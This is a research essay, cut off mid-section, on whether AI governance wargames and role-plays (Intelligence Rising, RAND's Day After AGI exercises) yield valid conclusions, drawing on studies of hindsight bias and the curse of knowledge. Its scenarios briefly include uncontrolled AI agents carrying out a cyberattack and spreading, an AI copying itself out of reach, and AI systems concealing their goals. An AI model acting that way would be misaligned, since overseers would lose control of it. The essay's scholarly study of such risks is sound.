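# Validity of wargames and role-play exercises in AI governance research: what players know, the roles they play, and the safeguards

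## What these exercises are and what a valid conclusion from one would be

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis, see the consequences, and then decide again. Wargames developed in Prussia in the late 18th century as a way to teach military strategy, and by the 1960s analysts were using them to think about nuclear catastrophe. Their use has since spread well beyond the military. *How Can the Coast Guard Use Gaming?* (Tingstad, Wong and Savitz, 2020) lists the Federal Reserve and the American Red Cross among the organisations that use some version of wargaming. Since at least 2017, researchers have also run such exercises in AI governance, the study of how states, companies and international bodies should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. They put people in the positions of presidents, ministers and heads of AI companies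 and watch what they do as the technology advances.

Researchers have little history to study because the crises that worry them have few or no precedents. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) uses the policy scholar Edward Parson's criteria for when a role-play is worth running. The outcome should depend on how several parties react to one another, nobody should have a good list of the options, and large organisations may have to work together. AI policy meets all three criteria, but how far anyone should believe an exercise's results depends on how the organisers designed it.

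### Wargame, tabletop exercise, role-play

The definitions differ mainly in how much structure they require. Peter Perla's, which Tingstad and colleagues quote, covers any model or simulation of warfare in which human players' decisions affect events and events in turn affect their decisions. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, do not require warfare. They define a wargame as having human players, an immersive scenario, rules the players must follow and outcomes that follow from their choices, so it could also be about an earthquake or a trade deal. Ellison and Shepherd (2025) give a stricter definition in *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?* It requires opponents with incompatible aims, and rules for success and failure that the organisers set beforehand and disclose to the players.

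In a tabletop exercise, people sit around a table or on a video call and work through a crisis, usually in a few hours and with little equipment. Tingstad and colleagues consider this similar to wargaming but distinct from it. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) instead classes it as a mid-sized wargame, between a decision game of an hour or two and a full-scale event that lasts days and takes months to prepare. In role-play, people take on roles and act out a situation as realistically as they can. Most wargames and many tabletop exercises also involve role-play. Because practitioners disagree on the boundaries, "exercise" here means any of these, and a "run" is one group playing an exercise from start to finish.

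### Three families of AI exercise

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as an unstructured role-play among researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, who added rules in 2019. Two of its four teams play states (the United States and China), and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team commits to its moves before learning what the others have done. A team may take two policy actions, written in its own words, and also divides its AI research effort over a "technology tree", a chart of which advances unlock which others. It can keep a policy action or a research project secret. The facilitator, who presents the scenario and leads the session, then works out the results using dice and running scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024, which totalled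 almost 200 hours of play and most often involved eight to 12 people.

The Day After AGI games come from RAND, an American policy research organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour, two-turn format for ten to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the four runs it reports, the players made up the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president, and the facilitator chaired the meeting as the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, the players faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody could trace. In the second, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack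 and were spreading. A later RAND report brings together 26 runs held between June 2025 and February 2026 using five other scenarios, including one on European energy and one on business and civil society. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the number of its "Day After" simulations in the hundreds. RAND has also built Tsunami, a game with a different format, about how AGI would change relations between states.

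The AI Futures Project is the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its tabletop exercise covers a similar scenario. Players represent governments and AI companies, and someone also plays the AI systems, a role that the standard forms of the other two families lack. That player decides what the systems' goals are and how open they are about them, while the other players can only guess.

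### The working parts

All three have the same six parts, and each part is a place where the result can go wrong.

Most groups that played Intelligence Rising already existed (university courses, think tanks, staff of AI companies) and booked a session. The RAND team invited current and former officials, along with analysts who knew AI policy.

Each player then gets a role brief, written instructions explaining who the character is and what they want and know. An early version of Intelligence Rising had eight named offices, including the Chinese president and the head of Alphabet's AI lab, with a sheet for each organisation and each character. RAND asks much less of its players, an approach Smith and colleagues call "light roleplay". Players represent the interests of their office but may depart from them, and they don't have to imitate a past or present holder of the post.

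The scenario fixes the starting point and the pace. RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players that anything the script doesn't mention is the same as today. A run of Intelligence Rising covers many years, at about two years per turn, so the players and facilitator invent most of its world.

Information means what each player is told. A hidden state is a fact about the scenario that the organisers keep from some or all of the players. For example, the source of the cyberattack was hidden during the first turn of RAND's exercise, and a team's secret research project is hidden from its rivals. Avin and colleagues describe a debriefing immediately after play in which the facilitator reveals whatever was hidden and players can object to how particular actions turned out.

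Adjudication is deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions. It can rest on rules, dice, someone's judgment or a mixture, and in this respect the AI exercises are far from Ellison and Shepherd's definition. Intelligence Rising has rules for research and for contests of power, but when a team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator must decide the outcome on the spot. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that their three facilitators handled such cases somewhat differently. RAND's players have no opponent at the table, and the second turn is written in advance, so their advice in the first turn has little chance to change the news they get in the second. RAND's exercise could fairly be called a structured discussion with roles. The fixed script gives every group the same crisis, but it also means that the second turn shouldn't be read as a consequence of the first.

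The last part of an exercise is its record, which is the only evidence available to anyone who wasn't there. RAND assigns notetakers to write down the issues players argued over and the capabilities and plans they wished they had. For Intelligence Rising, the main documents are forms that facilitators filled in after a run and reports they wrote for some clients.

### What an exercise is for

Whether these parts are in good order depends on the purpose. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, sorted the games that inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise:

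- System exploration draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. RAND's AGI series belongs mostly here, since its organisers want to know which questions players try to answer and what they find missing.
- Alternative conditions games change the circumstances of a decision and compare. One committee might hear that the attack came from China and another that nobody knows.
- Innovation games look for options that nobody has yet put forward, say a way for two rival states to check that neither is training a forbidden model.
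- Evaluation games judge what players do against a standard. An AI company could test whether its managers follow their own safety policy when a competitor is about to overtake them.

All four produce information for somebody outside the game. Teaching is a different aim and leads to different design choices. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, her review of Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, gives the example of an instructor who wants players to leave with a healthier fear that conventional fighting could turn nuclear. That instructor has good reason to build a game that escalates, while a scholar who wants to know whether cyberattacks make nuclear use more likely has good reason not to. Bartels writes in an essay on military education that the experience of an open role-play can leave players firmly convinced of false lessons, which the instructor then has to correct.

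Intelligence Rising has been used for both teaching and research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a tabletop exercise "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", but they also draw strategic findings from it and advise governments to consider strict regulation before the science is settled and to study nationalisation early. They argue that the game is also useful for exploring plausible futures because players can try almost anything. They acknowledge weaknesses, including that the same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper.

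One design choice shows why the double purpose matters. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would feel how quickly things might move. This is reasonable for teaching, but it affects one of the findings, that governments in the game react late and their policies go stale, because faster AI progress makes a government look slower. The designers later judged that the faster pace had been closer to reality than their estimates, which makes the finding less of an artefact than it might have been. But they say they did not intend the pace to be accurate, so methodologically this was luck.

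Researchers can still legitimately learn from a teaching game. Bartels points to the US Naval War College between the world wars, where games for educating officers also contributed to the tactics of the Pacific war. She attributes the new ideas to running games many times, with different set-ups, roles and rules, while a permanent staff analysed the results between runs.

### Internal, external and ecological validity

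There is no agreed test of whether an exercise was any good. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, wrote that the field had no accepted criteria for telling whether a game is fatally flawed, and that organisational politics too often determines which games count as successes. Three standards from the social sciences help, but they are easy to confuse with one another.

Internal validity is the extent to which a difference in outcomes comes from the factor under study rather than something else in the exercise. In RAND's four runs of the cyberattack scenario, the first group had twelve analysts and two people from government, while the fourth consisted of eleven current or former officials. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the available options as it went along. If the fourth group had favoured military action more than the first, nobody could have said whether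 the cause was experience in office, the revisions or the chance mix of personalities. Smith and colleagues pool the groups to collect issues and ideas rather than comparing them in this way, and a varied set of players helps with that.

External validity is the extent to which an exercise's results hold for real decision-makers and events. In none of the 43 runs of Intelligence Rising did a team hold back its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator put the choice to the deploying team in almost all of them. It would be very bad news if company boards behaved the same way. But these players were near the end of a four- or five-hour session, with victory conditions to meet and nobody's life at stake, which might have made them more reckless than a real board. They might also have been less reckless, because many of them came from circles where people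 worry about AI risk, and a real board has investors to answer to. More runs of the same kind would not settle whether real boards would act as the players did.

Ecological validity is the extent to which behaviour under test conditions mirrors behaviour in the real world, and Lin-Greenberg and colleagues see it as the main advantage of wargames. According to Tecott's summary of their argument, games absorb people more than other methods do, elite players resemble actual decision-makers more than the usual survey sample does, and players must interact with each other and face the consequences of their decisions. Suppose a researcher wants to know how Washington would respond to a rogue AI. A questionnaire would get one person's answer in private. In a simulated committee, the player representing the Treasury can object to the cost of shutting down networks, and the others must reply. That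 is closer to a real decision, although real principals would also have staff and classified briefings, and would probably be short of sleep.

Tecott accepts that wargames are closer to life than survey experiments, but argues that they may still not be close enough to support conclusions about real leaders, especially when the scenario involves destroyed cities and millions of dead. She adds two problems that better immersion would not solve. What people do in one storyline may not carry over to another, and players may portray the adversary badly. Both problems matter for AI exercises, most of which need somebody to play, or at least imagine, the government of China.

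### Four kinds of claim

The validity an exercise needs depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw from it. There are four kinds of conclusion, and each requires more validity than the one before.

The most modest conclusion is that something could happen. One run is enough to support it, provided that the real parties could have made the same moves and the outcome didn't depend on a far-fetched ruling by the facilitator. In quite a few runs of Intelligence Rising, the bloc that had fallen behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its most advanced system. A planner who had never considered such an attack now has to consider it. It doesn't matter much that the players were students, since anyone can inspect how one event led to the next.

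To support a stronger claim, about why it might happen, the researcher needs the players' reasons as well as their moves, recorded at the time if possible. RAND's exercises are most useful for claims of this kind. In all four runs the discussion centred on who was behind the attack. According to the notes, players wanted to mobilise to deter a move on Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they did not see how the United States could do both. A real official could follow that argument and perhaps rebut it. It would still be weak evidence if it relied on something that only the player believed, or left out something that any real official would know.

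Another claim is that some factor changes the outcome, for instance that better tools for tracing attacks would make war less likely. Players who say in discussion that they would have acted differently with more information are offering a hypothesis about themselves. To test it, a researcher has to run the exercise many times, varying only that factor and assigning players to the versions at random. This design is called an experimental wargame. Bartels's alternative conditions games are best suited to this kind of claim, which should be judged by its internal validity.

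The hardest claims to support are about how often something would happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in around a third of their most recent runs, access to computing power was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan. That frequency describes these players, under these rules and with these facilitators. Turning it into a real-world probability would require players who decide as the real leaders would, starting scenarios in proportion to their likelihood, and adjudication with the right odds. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. A die roll usually helps to settle whether the final AI system in Intelligence Rising is safe, so the share of runs that end well depends in part on the odds the designers chose, however many runs are played.

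The question a sponsor asks influences which level an exercise can reach. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to generate areas for later analysis, and focused ones more specific hypotheses. Neither kind of question usually produces a tested result.

### Thought experiment or data

These claims rest on two views of what an exercise is. Ellison and Shepherd regard a wargame as an immersive thought experiment. The players use what they know from experience, evidence and theory to build a working model of their situation, then make decisions based on it. The researcher learns about that model. A decision is therefore a valid output if it faithfully reflects how the player understood the situation, whether or not it succeeded, since success may have depended on dice. Researchers should not expect two groups to make the same decisions, because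 different people build different models, and the same person may build a different one a month later.

Ellison and Shepherd acknowledge that nobody can see players' models, so researchers have to infer them from decisions. This is difficult because two players can reach the same decision through quite different reasoning. A minister who refuses to shut down the data centres may think the AI is harmless, or may think it has already copied itself elsewhere. Ellison and Shepherd therefore want much fuller records of play and much closer analysis of them.

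Lin-Greenberg and colleagues treat games as a source of social-science data, useful where events are rare or evidence is hard to observe. Players are research subjects and their decisions are observations, so the usual concerns about recruitment, bias and generalisability apply. Under this approach, researchers have to explain or average out disagreement between groups, whereas Ellison and Shepherd expect such disagreement and find it interesting in itself.

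Tecott finds a tension in this second view. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend games for testing theories, yet they warn designers to aim for realism rather than prediction, and say that games are better at explaining why an outcome occurred than at forecasting it. She asks how one can test a theory about what causes behaviour without making at least probabilistic predictions, and suggests that a well-designed experiment with many runs should shift a scholar's estimate of what a factor does. The method's advocates may therefore be claiming too little for it. But she also notes that games are expensive, would not use them where real-world data is readily available, and worries about adjudicators who work under time pressure, out of sight, and sometimes push play where they want it to go.

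The thought-experiment view fits most of what AI governance researchers have done. Nobody has sat on a Principals Committee while a rogue AI took over factories, so players have no established behaviour to reproduce and can only supply reasoning. That reasoning can support claims that something could happen and why. It cannot support claims that a factor changes the outcome, let alone claims about how often something happens. A researcher who wants to make either kind of claim has to meet the requirements of the data view as well as use its terms.

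A decision can also meet Ellison and Shepherd's standard by accurately reflecting the player's model, even if that model is wrong about AI or is one the character could never have held. If someone who has read a great deal about deceptive AI systems plays a senator who has read nothing about them, the decisions will reflect the player's own thinking and be a poor guide to what the senator would do.

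## What players know that their characters would not

Out-of-character knowledge is anything a player knows or believes that their character would not in the scenario, as when a well-read player is cast as an uninformed senator. Organizers can ask players to set this knowledge aside. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people can do this, and the results are discouraging on the whole, though they vary considerably with the task.

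### Four kinds of out-of-character knowledge

Some players have technical knowledge of AI that their characters would lack. Suppose an engineer who trains language models plays the Treasury secretary. She knows that anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model elsewhere, so she asks about security at the data centre before anyone else thinks of it. A real secretary might ask the same question after a staff briefing, so organisers can treat the engineer's knowledge as advice the secretary would have received anyway. Technical knowledge is therefore often the least harmful kind of extra knowledge, though it still makes the character quicker and more confident than the real one would be.

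Players' beliefs about AI risk are harder to excuse in this way. One engineer can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another with the same training can put it at 50%, and a staff briefing would not give the Treasury secretary whichever estimate the player happens to hold. These beliefs also include expectations about people, such as that companies will cut corners under pressure or that China would never honour a treaty.

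Players may also know what happened after the scenario's date. This is clearest when an exercise replays a real decision, since students who play OpenAI's board in November 2023 know that the chief executive it dismissed returned within days. Exercises set in the future develop the same problem as time passes. Someone who plays a scenario in December 2026 that was written in early 2025 knows what really happened in its first year and a half. RAND's near-future settings avoid most of this problem if the team keeps moving the date forward.

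Finally, players can often tell what the organisers would like to show. The character has no organisers, so anything the player does to please them is out of character by definition. Psychologists call the cues that give the organisers' hopes away demand characteristics. (Guessing the hidden plot is a separate problem, since a player can do that without caring what the organisers want.)

The same player often brings all four kinds of knowledge. Someone who works on AI safety is likely to know the technology, have firm views on the danger and have met the people running the session. This makes it hard to tell afterwards which kind of knowledge influenced a decision.

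### Trying to forget an outcome

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) describes the classic experiments on whether people can ignore what they know. Students in Israel read accounts of about 150 words of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the event had ended, which was false for three of them. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read of an outcome thought it more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version, students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told that Britain had won gave it 57.2%.

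Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The gap was still 9.2 points. Another group guessed the answers of students at other universities who had not learned the outcome, which is closer to playing a role, and their gap was 8.7 points. Neither gap was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points. The later experiments used different students, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the instructions removed no more than about a fifth of the effect.

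Knowing the outcome also changed which facts looked important. Students rated the relevance of each statement in the account on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats averaged 5.78 among students who believed that Britain had won and 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Something similar probably happens when a player reads a briefing. Someone who has read about deceptive AI will notice a line about a model behaving oddly in a test, while a real minister might skim past it. Telling that player to assume a lower chance of catastrophe does not change what the player noticed.

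Later researchers have mostly, but not always, found the effect again. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people answer as if they did not know the outcome. With 890 participants, they found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. They also repeated a related experiment on judgments about the future with 608 people, and FORRT gives the difference there as 0.40. The atlas records the other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Both combined the experiment with research on depressive symptoms. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites findings of the bias in a wide range of settings, including patent evaluation and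 clinical diagnosis. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

### Guessing what less informed people think

Hindsight experiments mostly ask people to recover their own earlier ignorance. A player has to reproduce somebody else's. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, studied this with money at stake. They first had 51 business students read investors' reports on eight real companies, with figures up to 1979, and predict each company's earnings for 1980. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. The ideal forecaster would ignore the extra figure, because the first group never saw it. Camerer and colleagues express the failure to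 ignore it as a mixture:

guess about the others' forecast = (1 − w) × the others' actual forecast + w × one's own better-informed forecast

If w is 0, the extra knowledge has no influence, and if w is 1, people act as though everyone knew what they know. Students who had seen the real 1980 earnings guessed that the first group's predictions were closer to those earnings than they were, even though a guess within 10% of the right answer earned a dollar. Students who had not seen the figure showed no such bias, which is good evidence that seeing it caused the bias.

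Thirteen students who got feedback with the right answer after every guess were as biased as 19 who did not. Trading reduced the bias in students' judgments by about half when groups of nine bought and sold assets that paid out the first group's average prediction. Camerer and colleagues found that the less biased traders had some idea that they were less biased and traded slightly more often. A discussion around a table has no market price to correct the bias, and the person who talks most about AI may well be the one with the most knowledge to set aside.

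However, *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021), in which readers judged whether somebody else would take a message as sarcastic, concluded that feedback does improve perspective-taking. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning* (2014) reports attempts to repeat a well-known experiment in which adults know where an object is and predict where a character who doesn't know will look for it. The first attempt found no effect of knowledge. The second found one, but it depended less than in the original experiment on whether the character's mistake was plausible. So the bias is stronger in some tasks than in others, but it is not confined to students. *Political polarization* lists studies in which lawyers overestimated what jurors know about memory research and doctors overestimated what their patients know about medicine.

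### Adjusting from one's own view

How people seem to do the task may help explain the variation. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) propose that people start from their own view and adjust it in small steps until they reach a plausible guess about the other person. Because they stop at the first plausible guess, it tends to be too close to their own view.

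In one of their five experiments, students listened to a Queen song played backwards. Of those listening for the phrase "It's fun to smoke marijuana", 88% heard it, while none of those who didn't know about the phrase did. The students who heard it realised that their uninformed peers would find it harder to hear, but still estimated that about half of them would.

In another experiment, students managed to ignore what they knew when they had time to think, but not when they were rushed. The 96 students read about an event in a man's life, heard a deliberately ambiguous answering-machine message from him, and judged whether a listener who did not know the background would think he was being sarcastic. Students who had three seconds to answer said yes 66% of the time when the background pointed to sarcasm and 28% when it pointed to sincerity. Among students who could take their time, the figures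 were 50% and 45%, not a significant difference.

Offering a reward for accuracy also reduced the bias. People who knew which of two drinks was Coke and which was Pepsi estimated, on average, that 64.8% of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. When the most accurate estimate would win a $50 gift certificate, the average fell to 54.4%, closer to the 50% found in a pilot test. Camerer and colleagues concluded that incentives do not reduce the bias, but they paid all of their participants for accuracy. Their experiment shows that the bias can persist when people are rewarded for accuracy, but it had no unpaid group to show whether the bias would have been larger without the reward.

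This suggests that the pace of play matters in an exercise. Organisers often put players under time pressure to make a crisis feel real. Such pressure probably does make real officials rely on their first instincts, but a player who does the same is relying on their own instincts rather than those of the official they are playing.

### Wanting to help

An instruction is even less useful against demand characteristics. The psychiatrist Martin Orne made the term well known in a 1962 article, *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*. He had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits and asked them to add neighbouring numbers, 224 additions to a sheet. They were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. Orne then had participants tear each finished sheet into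 at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still continued for several hours.

He concluded that people who agree to take part in an experiment want to be good participants and want the study to succeed. They look for hints about its purpose and act on them, often without being much aware of it. Asking them to behave naturally doesn't solve this, because a cooperative person will then try to look natural.

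AI exercises give players plenty of hints about what the organisers want. Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that one of Intelligence Rising's two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. The game's technology tree includes safety research, and under some conditions everybody loses. A player who wants to help the organisers might therefore champion safety, but might equally let the disaster happen, because a disaster illustrates the risks more vividly. A researcher who knows that players want to please the organisers therefore still can't predict which they will do.

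### How little leakage it takes

The equation of Camerer and colleagues can be carried over to a decision made in a role. The following numbers are invented. The head of an AI company must decide whether to launch a new system. The character puts the chance that the launch ends in catastrophe at 5% and would delay if it were above 15%. The player's own figure is 40%. If the player's estimate in the role is a mixture of the two, then

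estimate in role = (1 − w) × 5% + w × 40% = 5% + w × 35 percentage points

This exceeds 15% when w is greater than 10/35, or about 0.29. A player with a w of 0.25, who has moved three-quarters of the way from their own view to the character's, estimates 13.75% and launches, while a player with a w of 0.3 estimates 15.5% and delays. More generally, the decision changes when w passes the gap between the character's estimate and the character's threshold, divided by the gap between the character's estimate and the player's.

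The same calculation shows when leakage does no harm. If the character would delay only above 30%, w has to exceed 0.71 before the decision changes. If the player's own figure is 10%, no amount of leakage can change it. Leakage can also make a player less cautious than the character. A player who puts the risk at 1%, playing an executive who puts it at 20%, will launch against the character's judgment once w passes about 0.26.

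Suppose a researcher runs the original scenario many times, and half the players have a w of 0.2 and half a w of 0.4. Their estimates in the role are 12% and 19%, so half the runs end in a launch and half in a delay. The character is the same in every run and would have launched, but someone who looked only at the decisions might conclude that heads of AI companies are evenly divided.

The figure of 0.29 is only a rough guide, because real players don't necessarily compare a probability with a threshold, and they may bring their own threshold as well as their own estimate. An executive's estimate of 12% leads to a delay if the player privately thinks that 10% is too much. Dividing Fischhoff's 8.7 points by his 10.8 gives a w of roughly 0.8, while w was close to 0 for the unhurried students in the sarcasm experiment. Players with a written role and 20 minutes to think are probably somewhere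 in between, and many could plausibly be above 0.29.

### Who has played Intelligence Rising

The players of Intelligence Rising had a lot of knowledge to set aside. At least 39 of the 43 runs that Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In at least ten runs, more than half of the players already worked in those fields. In another 15, more than half were training to join them, and 14 more had at least a couple of players from either group. Five runs took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and treats AI risk as one of its main concerns. Most of the other groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and the designers acknowledge that players tended to be people already interested in AI strategy and risk.

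Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this expertise strengthens the game by making players' actions more realistic. This is partly right, because someone who knows how AI companies work is less likely to have one do something impossible. But a player can know what a company could do without believing what its chief executive believes, and the number of experts playing doesn't show whether any of them share those beliefs.

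There is some evidence that players' knowledge changed how they played. The facilitators noticed that players knew more about AI risk and safety over the years, and that this tended to steer sessions towards the harder problems of racing and coordination. The first couple of turns were usually about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, with more catastrophic risks coming up later in the game, especially in runs before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The core rules barely changed over the period, so they are unlikely to explain the shift. Changes in the players may explain it, but so may changes in the facilitators' own views over the same years, and the evidence consists of what those facilitators remember.

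Players' backgrounds also affected how they played the same roles. Those with technical training often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to institutions and markets. Players' own prior beliefs, rather than their roles, also limited what they would accept. They often objected to a future in which one company becomes rich enough to take control of everything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this may be sound judgment about markets or a failure to imagine something unfamiliar.

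Somebody took on the role of AI safety champion in almost every run. This would be encouraging if it reflected how governments and companies behave, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that it could instead come from players' personal biases, or from a team's calculation that talking about safety will earn it soft power. In some runs the champion emerged only midway, perhaps because players had begun to see the danger during the game. That would be a legitimate result, since a real official could learn the same thing from the same events. To distinguish it from a belief the player already held, researchers would need to know what the player believed before the game.

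In the endgame, teams still deployed their most advanced systems, even though many players knew the arguments for waiting. This suggests that having so many safety-minded players did not make the game too cautious. It has at least three possible explanations. The players may have successfully set their own beliefs aside. The rules may have rewarded winning so strongly that beliefs about risk made no difference. Or the players may also have believed that companies in a race always deploy, and acted out that belief. People who worry about AI tend to have read a lot about races, and a player who expects executives to be reckless could easily play one as more reckless than real executives are.

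I don't think the published evidence can separate these readings.

 The facilitators' recollections fit all of them, so the direction of the bias has to be measured and cannot be assumed.

### Two Moonshots and the meaning of AGI

RAND's exercises raise the problem differently, because their light style of role-play lets players use their own judgment. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise. In the first turn, players acting as senior US officials learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for government support after passing a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

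Players' advice depended on how they defined AGI, because the definition determined how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to favor speeding up American work or countering China's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

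None of these beliefs comes with an office such as secretary of defence. If two groups give the president opposite advice, it may be because one of them happened to include three people with a particular definition of AGI. Still, a real committee would probably be divided too. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports on a meeting that January of policymakers, including two members of Congress, and outside experts, who broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could pose serious risks even though the concept of AGI is contested. The six runs cannot show how a real committee would be divided, since that depends on who holds the posts.

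Predd and colleagues openly report the link between players' beliefs and their advice, which is arguably the exercise's most useful finding. A reader can examine the reasoning behind the claim that officials who think AGI confers a lasting lead will want to act fast, without knowing how many players held that belief. The runs don't support the unconditional claim that officials will want to act fast.

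### Why informed players are still worth having

An organiser might reply that experts are useful because people who know nothing about AI are unlikely to think of the decisions, capabilities and plans a government might need. The aim is to find out what these are. Girven describes the goal of RAND's series as preparedness, not prediction.

Intelligence Rising offers some support for this. Players on its government teams often struggled to come up with inventive or effective regulation, and some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were pursuing the most advanced systems in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this as a reason for governments to bring in outside experts early. If a player knows how to verify that a rival isn't training a forbidden model, it would be a mistake to stop her from mentioning it just because the foreign minister she is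 playing wouldn't have thought of it.

The reply succeeds for exercises that look for options, because an option is worth having whoever thought of it, and other experts can check afterwards whether it would work. It fails when the organisers treat the fact that the government in their exercise adopted an option as evidence that a real government would. Some teams in Intelligence Rising paused AI development before reaching the most advanced systems, which frequently led to better outcomes, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic". Those runs give researchers good reason to study a pause, but they are weak evidence that anyone would agree to one.

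### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to record what players believe before they play. Researchers can use a short private questionnaire to ask when players expect AGI, what they mean by it, how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they think the exercise is meant to show. It has to come first because players who have just watched an AI system take over the world in a game cannot reliably recall how risky they thought AI was beforehand. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

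The questionnaire has a drawback, because a page of questions about catastrophe hints at what interests the organisers. Sending it out a week earlier, mixed with questions on other subjects, should help. If there are enough groups, the organisers can also give it to only half of them and see whether the other half plays differently.

To detect leakage during play, organisers can ask players at each important decision for their own estimate and their character's. If the role brief puts the character at 5%, the player's own estimate is 40% and the player answers 12% for the character, then w is 7/35, or 0.2. Where the brief gives no figure, researchers can compare people who played the same role in different runs. If those with higher estimates of their own also give higher ones for the character, knowledge is leaking. A player may still write down 5% for the character and act on 40%, so it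 is also worth checking whether decisions follow the players' own estimates more closely than the ones they gave for their characters.

A better role brief may reduce the leakage in the first place. Most briefs tell players what the character wants.

A brief should also state what the character knows and believes about AI, and why. It might read, "You have had two briefings on AI. Your science adviser thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, and you suspect her of being overcautious. By AGI you understand a system that can do most office jobs." Epley and colleagues expect people to start from their own view mainly when they have to infer someone else's, and less when they already know what that person thinks. A brief like this leaves less to infer and gives players something specific to reconstruct, which Fischhoff's review suggests is more promising than a warning.

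The drawback of specifying a belief in the brief is that the designer partly determines the result if the decision depends heavily on that belief. Researchers also cannot learn what officials think about risk from an exercise whose brief sets it at 5%. It is sensible to run versions with different numbers and report how the decision changes. To learn what real officials believe, it is better to recruit them and leave the belief out of the brief.

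Comparing informed with uninformed groups gives the most direct evidence. RAND has had enough participants for a rough comparison. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a scenario about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants drawn from senior officials, analysts and subject experts. But experts and officials differ in much besides what they know about AI, including age, politics and experience of power. Camerer and Fischhoff avoided this difficulty by giving the extra knowledge to some participants and withholding it from others. Organisers of an exercise can't remove an expert's knowledge, but they can recruit people who know little about AI and give half the groups, chosen at random, an hour's teaching on AI risk before every group reads the same role briefs. If the taught and untaught groups make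 the same decisions, what was taught probably matters little in that scenario. If they don't, the difference gives some idea of how far a room full of specialists might have moved the result.

Orne suggested a way to check for demand characteristics without extra runs. The organisers show the invitation, scenario and rules to people who resemble the intended players but will not take part. They ask these people what they think the organisers hope to find and how they would be expected to behave as players. If most of them predict the actual outcome, the organisers cannot tell whether the players were responding to the crisis or to what they thought the organisers wanted.

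## What characters would know that players do not, and who should play

Many players also lack knowledge that their characters would have. A defence secretary has learned a great deal that a student or an analyst playing one has not. In one way this is harder to deal with than players knowing things their characters shouldn't, because players can try to ignore a fact they know, but they can't recall one they never learned, and they often don't realise they lack it.

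### What comes with an office

Some of what office-holders know is tacit, learned on the job and probably never written down. An official who has spent a year trying to get two departments to agree on an export rule knows how such rules fail. A student playing the commerce secretary, who lacks that experience, announces the rule and moves on without considering whether the departments would agree to it.

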